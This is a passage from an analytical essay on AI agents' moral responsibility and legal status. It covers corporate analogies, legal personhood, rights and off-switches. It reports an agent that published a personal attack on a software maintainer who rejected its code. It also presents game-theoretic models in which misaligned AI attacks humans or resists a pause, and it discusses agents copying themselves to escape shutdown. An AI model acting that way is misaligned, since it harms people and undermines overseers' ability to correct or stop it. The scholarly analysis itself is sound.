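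Bhargava and Velasquez also argue that the practical reasons for holding companies responsible don't carry over to AI. Pettit argues that without corporate responsibility, people could set up companies to do harm for which no individual would be fully to blame. He adds that punishing a whole company gives its shareholders an incentive to put checks on its managers. Bhargava and Velasquez answer that people who set up a company for a bad purpose are responsible for doing so. They accept that collective punishment can deter, but consider it unjust to those who took no part. In any case, B has no shareholders or managers inside it to check each other. A penalty on B might lead the company to redesign it, but then the company would be responding to the penalty.

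In another of their examples, a racist programmer writes software for approving mortgages and later gives up his racist beliefs, but the software continues to discriminate. If all the members of a racist group gave up such beliefs, the group would change, because its members would remove its racist policies. The difference is smaller than this suggests, since a bank's staff could give up their prejudices and still apply an old scoring formula without realising that it discriminates. But a company, unlike B, does need people to carry out its acts.

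Bhargava and Velasquez conclude that companies are in one respect worse candidates for responsibility than AI agents. A company can't refuse to do what its members decide, so it nearly always has an excuse, like a man who can't avoid committing a crime because a neuroscientist has altered his brain. An AI agent that acts by itself doesn't have this excuse.

The court is a counterexample. Its judges cast the votes, but none wanted it to find the defendant liable, so it wasn't just carrying out their wishes. Bhargava and Velasquez also challenge their opponents to describe a group that has an excuse for something bad it did and whose attitudes weren't just its members' own. Suppose a forged document persuades Judges 2 and 3 that the contract was valid. The court wrongly finds the defendant liable, though no judge believed that he was, and its excuse is that someone deceived it.

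They argue more convincingly that a bad intention must actually cause the harm. They imagine a Mafia boss who plans to kill a rival at a wedding. Before he can act, the toddler in his arms shoots the rival with a real gun that the child mistakes for a toy. The boss wanted the death, but he didn't murder anyone. Likewise, a company with a reckless policy isn't responsible for an oil spill that a saboteur caused. Whether an intention caused the harm may be easier to check for software than for a company. If B's goal was to get the processor and A's job crashed, rerunning B from a saved copy without that goal could show whether the job would still have crashed.

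### What survives of the comparison

List concedes part of the objection. People constitute a company, but they only cause an AI system to exist and run. The voting results show that a group's judgments can differ from its members' even though the group consists of them, and List has no similar proof about AI systems and their makers. He doesn't think he needs one, because the proof addresses the worry that a company's acts are nothing more than its members' acts. That worry doesn't arise for B, whose acts don't consist of its programmers' acts.

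This seems right, but it shows only that B is a separate agent, which isn't enough to make B morally responsible. A guard dog is also separate from its trainer, and we don't hold the dog morally responsible for a bite.

The company was also supposed to be an example of a non-human agent that can answer for itself. A well-run company can answer a moral complaint with reasons, but the people on its ethics committee do the listening and the reasoning. List replies that it doesn't matter how the organisation does this, as long as it can do it as a whole. Even so, the example shows only that people who can reason morally can also do so together, and provides no evidence that a system without such people could reason morally.

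If companies really are responsible, then, the comparison removes the objection that only individual human beings can be. But whether B is responsible depends on B's own abilities. Bhargava and Velasquez also leave this question open, and think it may be easier to argue about AI agents directly than by comparing them to companies.

### A rule for high-stakes systems

List proposes that regulators should allow autonomous AI in high-stakes settings, such as medicine and war, only if the system is fit to be held responsible or its legal representatives take full responsibility. He proposes a similar rule for powerful organisations, under which the ferry company should never have been allowed to run ferries if it was incapable of responsible moral agency.

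*Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a comment on List's paper, objects to both options. A diagnostic system might make fewer mistakes than doctors but be unable to make moral judgments, so banning it until it can make them would harm patients. Transferring the liability would burden people who, on List's own account, aren't fully responsible. Corporate officers agreed to such a role when they took their posts, but nobody holds a comparable position for an AI system. The comment suggests no-fault insurance for medical AI, which would compensate patients without requiring anyone to be liable.

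The first objection is less damaging than it looks because List's rule offers a choice. A hospital could use the diagnostic system if someone accepted liability for it. On the second objection, Himmelreich's account of control suggests who should accept it. The maker or hospital that puts the system into use controls whether patients face the risk, so holding it liable isn't arbitrary. Insurance would still be a sensible way to pay patients. But a patient who was paid still wouldn't know why the system had misdiagnosed her, and insurance would encourage safer systems only if premiums rose with the number of errors.

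### When nobody can find the operator

In February 2026 an agent running on OpenClaw, the program behind most Moltbook agents, submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used software library. When a maintainer rejected the code, the agent published a personal attack on the maintainer. It had a human-seeming identity on several sites, and for more than a week nobody could identify the person who ran it. The maintainer estimated that about a quarter of the online comments sided with the agent, mainly in discussions that linked directly to its blog. The agent posted an apology but kept submitting code to other projects.

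*No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) uses this case to study arrangements in which no one can be held to account, however hard people try. From 15 papers and 27 interviews with AI professionals, the researchers derived 20 conditions that prevent accountability, and they found 17 of them in OpenClaw. For example, the project has hundreds of contributors and no designated owner, and its licence disclaims liability. An OpenClaw agent can also rewrite the file that sets its character. More generally, when agents start sub-agents that start others, the chain can grow faster than anyone can trace it.

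The claim that no effort can succeed applies only while the arrangement stays the same. Nguyen and colleagues place the conditions on a continuum. Organisations can deal with some of them through existing measures, such as clearly allocating responsibility, while others require new rules or incentives. Accountability is impossible under any arrangement only at the far end, because software can't experience punishment or remorse. Even there, they think governments can make people liable regardless of fault or restrict the use of such agents. Most of the 17 conditions therefore seem to result from choices that people could reverse. If every agent had to carry a registration that led to its operator, the search for the operator might have taken minutes. The figure of 17 is also weak evidence about other systems, because it comes from three public sources on a single, unusually autonomous one.

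Everyone knew who made the lift, but the maker couldn't control what it learned, whereas the operator could have prevented the attack, according to Nguyen and colleagues, but nobody knew who the operator was. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* proposes splitting the concept of a responsibility gap along similar lines, into the difficulty of identifying who is to blame and the misalignment of control. Declaring the agent responsible would solve neither problem, and it would have given people less reason to look for the operator.

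### Populations of agents as group agents

Agents might also form a group agent among themselves. Laukyte (2017), in *Artificial agents among us*, argues that artificial agents should have rights like those of group agents if they meet the same conditions. She reports that List and Pettit describe a group agent as networked individuals who understand themselves as part of a group and act in a way that lets others recognise the group as rational.

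The naming-game populations don't fit this description. Their agents didn't know they were part of a population, and Flint and colleagues could predict the whole population's behaviour from how single agents responded to their memories, so ascribing a goal to the population would have explained nothing more. Adding sanctions doesn't change this. Vinitsky's agents keep a field mostly one colour much as List's villagers provide a public good, and what each agent has learned is enough to explain the result.

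The colluding pricing algorithms are a harder case. When the researchers forced one to cut its price, both prices later climbed back, as if the pair shared the goal of keeping them high. One way to test whether the pair is a group agent would be to create conditions in which it would earn more in total if one algorithm stopped selling. A group agent that pursued joint profit would have that algorithm stop. Two Q-learners presumably wouldn't do this, because each learns only from its own profit.

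The philosopher Virginia Held argued in 1970 that an organised group is more than a list of its members because a description of it must include its method for making decisions as a group. A convention can specify what each agent should do when another's file is in the folder, but it isn't such a method because it can't settle a new question on behalf of them all.

Suppose that A, B and C have to decide whether to bar another agent, D, from the processor for a day. They vote on whether D started a job, whether another agent's file was in place, and whether D could have seen the file. If their votes follow the same pattern as the judges', they will bar D although none of them would have done so alone. But one vote doesn't make them a group agent. They would also need to:

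- record their findings and apply them consistently to later cases;
- revise the findings when new evidence comes in; and
- act on the group's decision even when they disagree with it.

An observer who knew what each agent thought about D, but not what the group had decided before, would then often predict the group's decision on D wrongly. List's first premise would begin to apply, since treating the group as an agent would explain something that its members' separate opinions didn't.

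Many populations of software agents are less like a court than this example. If A, B and C are copies of one model with the same instructions and evidence, they will tend to vote alike, so the group's judgment will seldom differ from any member's. Sub-agents that carry out another agent's plan may be only parts of that agent. List similarly argues that even if part of a person's brain were an agent, the person's actions would still be her own and not that part's.

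To be responsible, the group would also have to judge whether its own decisions are right or wrong and act on those judgments. If its members can do this, the group might do it through them, as a company does. If none of them can, the ability would have to come from how they work together, and nobody has shown that it could.

Bhargava and Velasquez's objections to corporate responsibility would apply to such a group, though not to a single AI agent, because the group acts through other agents. The group could plead that its members controlled it, and suspending all of them would also penalise any that had opposed the decision. The company could also delete the group's records or change its voting procedure overnight. As long as the company can do this, D's owner should take a complaint about the ban to the company.

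## Legal duties and rights for agents that are not moral persons

Even if B can't deserve blame, a legislature could give it legal duties or rights. Lawmakers have done this for companies, whose moral responsibility philosophers still dispute, and for things that nobody considers morally responsible. Hohfeld separated legal relations from the facts that bring them about, and a legislature can choose which facts create a legal relation. It therefore doesn't have to settle whether B is a moral person, but it must consider what a legal status for B would achieve and who would bear the risk.

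### A ship and a river

Leibo and colleagues treat personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a community can divide, so an AI agent might be able to sign contracts, and face penalties for breaking them, without being able to vote. They borrow the idea from research by Schlager and the political scientist Elinor Ostrom on property, which people also divide into separate rights. On many other accounts, an entity is either a person with the full set of human rights and duties or a mere thing.

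A ship has the responsibilities in the bundle. When a ship causes damage, its owner may live abroad or hide behind shell companies, so suing the owner may be futile. Maritime law therefore lets the victim sue the ship itself, without anyone having to believe that the ship did wrong. A court can arrest the ship and sell it if no owner comes forward to satisfy the claim.

The Whanganui River has had legal rights since 2017, when New Zealand made it a legal person after a struggle of more than a century. The law recognises the river as a living whole and an ancestor of the local Māori, but doesn't declare it conscious. The local Māori owe the river guardianship in return for what it has given them, and in Māori legal thought the river has already fulfilled its own duty by existing.

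Leibo and colleagues imagine an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. If it then harms someone, a court could treat it like the ship by seizing its funds or "arresting" its software.

This works only if officials can identify the agent, communicate with it and make it bear consequences, a condition that Leibo and colleagues call addressability. People have bodies and names, and companies have registered offices, but an agent might copy itself and carry on under new credentials, much as dishonest directors abandon an indebted company and start another. Leibo and colleagues suggest requiring agents to have a registration certificate to do business. A registrar could first check who operates the agent and what code it runs, and demand a deposit that the agent would forfeit for a violation. If a court revoked the certificate, other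 agents would have to refuse to deal with the offender or risk sanctions themselves.

That last rule is a metanorm like Axelrod's, but backed by officials. It is weak against an agent that doesn't need anyone's cooperation. Leibo and colleagues expect the few companies that train large models to check certificates before providing access, but an agent running on a downloaded model could avoid this check.

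A simpler rule would require every agent to have a human or a company as its owner or guardian. Leibo and colleagues doubt that this is enough, because owners can die or hide, and an owner the victim finds may argue that the agent's actions were unforeseeable. For agents with a known owner, they suggest adapting a device from Roman law. A slave owner could give a slave a separate fund for doing business, called a *peculium*, and the owner's liability was limited to that fund. The law could similarly require an AI agent to have registered capital or insurance to cover the damage it might do.

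### Duties without rights

In *Law-Following AI* (2025), O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues propose that developers design AI agents to obey human laws. They focus on agents that can do computer-based tasks as well as human experts, since such agents could also use computers to commit crimes. The agents would refuse to break the law even if the people they work for ordered them to. In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (2025), O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan add that governments should verify that agents obey the law before giving them any state power.

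Existing law imposes duties on persons, and AI agents aren't persons. O'Keefe (2025), in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, compares telling AI systems to follow the law with telling cows to follow it. He proposes making agents legal actors, which have legal duties but need not have legal rights. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, points to a possible precedent in Spanish law, which recognises "entities without legal personality".

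Courts could avoid creating a new status by using the fiction that an agent broke the law whenever a human who did the same thing would have broken it. Lawyers reason this way when they ask whether an act by a king who is immune from prosecution would otherwise have been illegal. O'Keefe accepts that the fiction is easy to adopt but expects it to fail as agents become less like people.

Suppose ten shops each use a copy of the same agent to set prices. The copies never communicate, but each can predict almost perfectly what the others will do, and all settle on a high price. A court applying the fiction would have to ask whether ten people who did this had made an illegal agreement, although no ten people could predict each other so well. The fiction also can't support a law that only an AI agent could break, such as a duty to record every copy it makes of itself. If agents were legal actors,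 a legislature could write rules for such cases, though it would still have to decide what the rules should be.

A legal actor with no right to own property has no money to pay damages. O'Keefe proposes making the people or firms it works for pay, under the rule that makes employers liable for wrongs their employees commit at work. That rule applies only if the employee committed a wrong, so the agent must have had a duty to breach. If B deleted a competitor's files while working for the company, the competitor could then sue the company without having to prove that any person there had been careless. B's own design should have prevented the deletion. If it failed to, a court could revoke B's registration under a scheme like the one Leibo and colleagues describe.

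Victims may be able to get compensation even if AI agents are not legal actors. The Institute for Family Studies' *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood* (2026) suggests that courts apply product liability when AI is a tool, and look to animal cases when it acts more independently. A court can make a dog's owner pay for a bite without finding that the dog breached a duty. This weakens the argument that agents must be legal actors for courts to make someone pay, but not the argument that developers need to know which laws an agent should obey.

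### A game in which penalties don't work

A penalty deters only an agent that has something to lose. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that AI systems will have nothing to lose unless the law gives them rights. They consider AI systems of roughly human ability whose goals differ from those of people. These systems could resist control but could not fight people without risk. The law treats them as property, so their owners may delete or retrain them at will. Each side can either attack the other, trying to disable it permanently, or ignore it and pursue its own goals. The table gives the AI's payoff first.

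| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AI ignores** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, like the choice about clearing the disk, so both sides attack and get 1,000, although each would get 3,000 if neither attacked. A law that threatened to punish the AI for attacking would not deter it, because the AI already expects deletion if humans win.

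A right against deletion would help only under certain payoffs. Suppose people may no longer delete the AI but can still make it work for them almost all the time. In Salib and Goldstein's example, an AI that obeys then gets 1,500 and the humans get 3,500. This arrangement is stable because the AI would get only 1,000 from a war, and the humans would get only 3,000 by leaving the AI alone.

To see how fragile it is, write W for the value of a one-sided victory and t for the part of it that the right transfers to the AI. Peace requires

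t > 1,000 and W − t > 3,000,

so W must be more than 4,000. If W is 3,999, the game is still a prisoner's dilemma, but no right of this kind can end it. The right is also hard to trust. Every point it gives the AI comes from the humans, who would therefore gain by abolishing it later.

### What contracts change

Salib and Goldstein would instead let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damage, as companies can. Without a court, a sale is a prisoner's dilemma, since the buyer gains by taking the goods and keeping the money. Both parties expect this, so they don't trade and each gets a payoff of 1. If a court makes whoever breaks the contract pay damages, either party gets 2 by breaking it and 3 by keeping it.

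The two sides can't sign a contract not to attack each other, because the winner of a war would leave the loser no court in which to sue. But they can make small contracts, such as trading an hour of computing time for help designing a vaccine. Each trade gives each side 3 points, and they can keep trading until one of them attacks. After 1,667 trades, each side has more than the 5,000 points it could have won by attacking first.

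This result depends on how much the players value the future. Salib and Goldstein ignore discounting and write that including it would generally only increase the number of trades required. But suppose each trade is worth 0.1 percent less than the previous one, because the players are impatient or because trade might break down. Even endless trade is then worth only 3/0.001 = 3,000, which is less than a successful attack. For endless trade to be worth more, the loss per trade has to stay below 0.06 percent. More frequent trade makes this easier, since less can go wrong between trades.

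Contracts also leave war as a second equilibrium, as Salib and Goldstein acknowledge. If the AI expects an attack, it gets 1,000 by attacking and 0 by trading. Let V be the total value of peaceful trade and p the probability, in the AI's estimation, that humans will trade rather than attack. The AI does better to trade if

pV > 5,000p + 1,000(1 − p), which simplifies to p > 1,000/(V − 4,000).

The AI has to be almost certain that humans will trade when V is just above 5,000, but a probability of 17 percent is enough when V is 10,000. Salib and Goldstein therefore recommend granting the rights early, while people could still control the AI without granting them. Giving up that control would be a real sacrifice, so it would be a credible sign that people intend to trade.

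Trade also requires people to have something worth buying. Salib and Goldstein give the example of a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour. She still pays an accountant $300 to do them, because doing them herself would cost her $500 in lost earnings. Similarly, an AI with too few chips might pay people to maintain its servers, even if it could do the job better itself. But if it was short of energy, which people need too, it might do better to seize the energy and let them starve. The rights also wouldn't restrain an AI that could win a war at almost no risk.

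Once an AI system has property and contracts, courts can punish it by taking away some of these, in proportion to the offence. Salib and Goldstein would use such penalties to enforce new duties. An AI would not be allowed to buy weapons or political influence, or to improve its own abilities without human oversight, and it might have to keep a record of how it used its computing power. They would also deny AI systems any right to improve themselves, to reproduce or to keep their affairs private, because such rights could let them gain power quickly or in secret. They make no firm recommendation on voting.

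The company can already control B, so B doesn't need a reason not to start a war. But the argument about penalties could apply to B if losing money or computing time would change what it does. Researchers could check this with Anagnou and Salge's test for a stake, by threatening B's account. Brakel (2026), in *Should AIs be people too?*, objects that nobody yet knows whether taking money from an AI system has the effect that a fine has on a person. Until then, a right to own property might give an agent power without giving courts an effective way to penalize it.

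### Reputation and other reasons for rights

*Can AI Agents have Rights?* (Su and Teo, 2026) offers four arguments for giving AI agents rights, none of which requires the agents to be conscious. One draws on the law of agency, which governs people who act on someone else's behalf. Another is that agents are becoming deeply embedded in social life, which creates pressure to fit their actions into existing rules on responsibility and liability. Both are good reasons to give agents some legal status, but duties without rights might be enough, an objection the paper discusses.

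Su and Teo next base a case for rights on what AI agents can do, suggesting that they could help solve problems that require many people to agree and coordinate. But being useful doesn't by itself give something a right, since traffic lights also coordinate people and have no rights. Their last argument is that rights would act as a counterweight to the companies that control AI. This would work only if agents used their rights independently of their developers. If a company trained a million agents to favour its interests and each had a right to sue, the company's power would probably grow.

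The law professor Wulf Kaal argues that a record of good conduct can give an agent something to lose even if it owns no property (abstract in Legal Theory Blog, *Kaal on Legal Rights for Intelligent Agents*, 2026). The risk of losing that record can discourage misconduct and make the agent better off accepting a temporary pause than resisting one.

Suppose B's record is worth 10 points to it, and B could gain another 3 by resisting a pause and continuing to work. If B resists, it has an even chance of being caught and losing the record, so it can expect 3 + 5 = 8 points. If it accepts the pause and is sure to keep its record, it has 10. But if there is a probability d that someone will wrongly destroy the record during the pause, accepting is worth only 10(1 − d), and B does better by resisting once d exceeds 20 percent. Kaal adds that the prospect of an indefinite pause can reverse the incentive.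 On this account, the important question is who can prevent the wrongful destruction of an agent's record.

The protection would resemble a Hohfeldian immunity if the company had no power to cancel B's record without an outside review. A record also has a practical advantage over money, because a new copy of an agent under a false name wouldn't have a record. But the risk of losing a record would deter only an agent that needed other people's trust. An agent planning a single large theft might have little use for its reputation afterwards.

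### Agents that cannot pay

Legal persons can own property, but they may not own enough to pay for the harm they cause. In Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026), Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank asks who pays when an AI entity with limited liability causes harm. Limited liability means victims can claim only what the entity owns, not the property of the people behind it.

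Suppose a firm runs 100 agents, each with $10,000 set aside, and one of them does $1 million of damage. If all the agents belong to one company, that company has $1 million and can pay in full. If the firm has put each agent in its own company, the victim gets $10,000 and the other 99 companies keep their money. Even with five agents to a company, the victim gets only $50,000. Setting up human businesses this way takes some effort, but Zucca points out that creating AI entities costs almost nothing.

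Pooling the money doesn't help if all the agents run on the same model. A single defect could make all 100 agents cause $1 million of damage each at the same time, leaving a pool of $1 million to pay for $100 million of harm. The model's developer is in the best position to prevent this, but under current liability rules it bears only a small part of the loss. Zucca compares the arrangement to a securitisation, in which a lender packages its loans and sells them to investors. Regulators require such a lender to keep at least 5 percent of the risk. He calculates that an AI developer would have enough reason to take care only if it bore nearly all the losses that the firms using its model can't pay.

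Ordinary capital rules might not provide that incentive either. Insurers in some systems must hold enough capital to survive all but the worst 0.5 percent of outcomes. If a shared defect has a 1 in 300 chance of causing a disaster, the disaster falls within that 0.5 percent, so the rule doesn't require capital to cover it. Under such a rule, a developer that cut the chance to 1 in 600 would halve the danger without reducing the capital it had to hold.

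Zucca proposes adding up the liability of all entities under common control, and making developers liable for defects in their models and requiring them to hold capital to pay for them. In the example, adding up liability would compensate the single victim, but if every agent failed, only the developer's liability and capital would help the other 99. The problem is an objection to personhood that is easy to obtain more than to personhood itself. It also applies to the *peculium*, which limits the owner's liability in the same way. O'Keefe's legal actors largely avoid it as long as the firms using them remain liable and can pay.

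### From a bank account to political power

In *The Rights Monster*, Hoel and Aguirre (2026) argue that almost any right granted to AI would start a slide towards a "rights monster" that disempowers people. They distinguish natural persons, who have rights because of what they are, from juristic persons such as companies, whose rights serve a practical purpose. They think that current AI systems are unlikely to be conscious, and that any consciousness the systems had would be the wrong kind for natural personhood. They object to juristic personhood because they fear people would lose control to AI. Brakel quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari's version of this fear, in which companies with no people behind them become the most successful in the world, lobby politicians and sue their opponents.

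Brakel adds that a company could copy an AI system millions of times overnight. If each copy had a vote, its owner could create an electorate. If each had a right to free speech, the copies could flood public debate and sue to stop anyone from limiting them. He also expects firms to use AI persons to shield themselves from liability, by giving the riskiest decisions to an entity they can allow to fail.

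Defenders of limited rights can point out that the law already grants some rights without others. Salib and Goldstein note that foreign companies can enforce contracts in American courts but have no free speech rights when they operate abroad. One right therefore needn't lead to all the others, but the example doesn't show that such limits would hold against agents that had grown rich and could pay for lobbyists. Even duties could make rights more likely. O'Keefe writes that once the law recognises an entity and imposes duties on it, granting it rights becomes easier. He sees this as an advantage because it keeps the option open, but Hoel and Aguirre have reason to see it as the start of a slippery slope.

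Hoel and Aguirre recommend that natural persons control every AI system, that the systems be registered, and that people be able to read their decisions in court. Registration fits well with Leibo and colleagues' proposal, and none of the three recommendations rules out legal actors. But human control conflicts with Salib and Goldstein's plan, which requires that an AI be able to refuse a bargain and keep what it earns. If a person could overrule every decision and take the proceeds, the AI would have little reason to expect anything from trade.

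### Shutting down a rights-holder

An agent with rights might also go to court to stop people from turning it off. Harari, Yoshua Bengio, Mustafa Suleyman and Max Tegmark have voiced this worry. Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, answer it under American law for the hardest case, supposing that some future AI system is a natural person with a right to continued existence. They don't claim that current language models have this right.

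Alexander and Simon's answer depends on the difference between suspending a system and deleting it. Operators can restart a suspended system later if they save its weights and current state. Courts already balance one person's rights against another's, and Alexander and Simon argue that the human right to protection from catastrophe would justify a mandatory off-switch in almost every scenario where safety was at stake. Permanent deletion would be much harder to justify. Similarly, the law lets police detain a dangerous suspect before trial but doesn't let them kill him.

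A suspension is reversible, so a reviewer who finds that it was a mistake can order a restart. Suspension also fits Kaal's argument, since an agent that expects to resume has less reason to resist. It fits less well if the suspension has no end date. Keeping an agent's weights does not benefit the agent if no one ever restarts it, so a right to existence would mean little without regular reviews that could lead to its release.

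Alexander and Simon show that rights need not make an off-switch illegal, but the switch might still not work. An agent that had copied itself to other computers could keep running there, whatever its legal status. They argue that a system with rights may be more willing to cooperate than one that people can delete at will, but that depends on the system believing that people will respect its rights. They regard their proposal as a fallback and accept that banning the development of such systems may be better.

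### The law in late 2026

In the United States, AI systems have no legal rights or duties of their own. When California sued over the conduct of OpenAI's agents in November 2026, it sued the company, not the agents, the Los Angeles Times reported.

Alexander and Caviola (2026) count bills against AI personhood in 12 states since 2022. Four have become law, in Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee. Idaho's law, the earliest, came before ChatGPT and also denied personhood to animals, inanimate objects and features of the environment. Its sponsor, Tammy Nichols, explained in an email reproduced in *Legal Personhood of Potential People* that natural rights come from human dignity and the Creator, not from algorithms, and that giving machines the same standing as people or companies would cause confusion in the courts.

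These laws change little for now, since AI systems had no rights before they passed. According to Alexander and Caviola, the laws' main effect is to stop judges from recognising AI persons on their own initiative. Some later bills go further. Wisconsin's would have barred AI systems from marrying or having any other legal rights or responsibilities, and declared that they aren't conscious. Because it covered responsibilities as well as rights, it would have ruled out O'Keefe's legal actors as well as Salib and Goldstein's rights-holders. Alexander and Caviola consider the bills premature, partly because a legislature can't settle a scientific question about consciousness by declaring an answer.

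In September 2026, Kentucky state representative Adrielle Camuel announced a bill that would confirm that AI is not a person and that nobody can use it as a shield from criminal liability (James, 2026, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*). A state could adopt the second rule without the first, since it could give agents duties and still hold the people who use them fully liable.

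Most voters seem to favour the bans' general aim. In a June 2026 poll that Brakel cites, 77 percent of registered voters said AI should always be treated as a tool under human control, and 11 percent said advanced systems should eventually be eligible for legal rights or personhood. These answers don't show what voters think of duties without rights, because someone could want agents both to have legal duties and to remain under human control.

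There may also be a way around the bans. Alexander and Caviola note that the bans don't address whether a non-person can run a company. Hoel and Aguirre report that Delaware is exploring a type of single-member company run entirely by an AI agent, and Argentina's president, Javier Milei, proposed "non-human corporations" in June 2026. Such a company could own property and make contracts even if its agent could not. In practice, the agent would then have most of what Salib and Goldstein want to give it, but not necessarily the duties they would attach.
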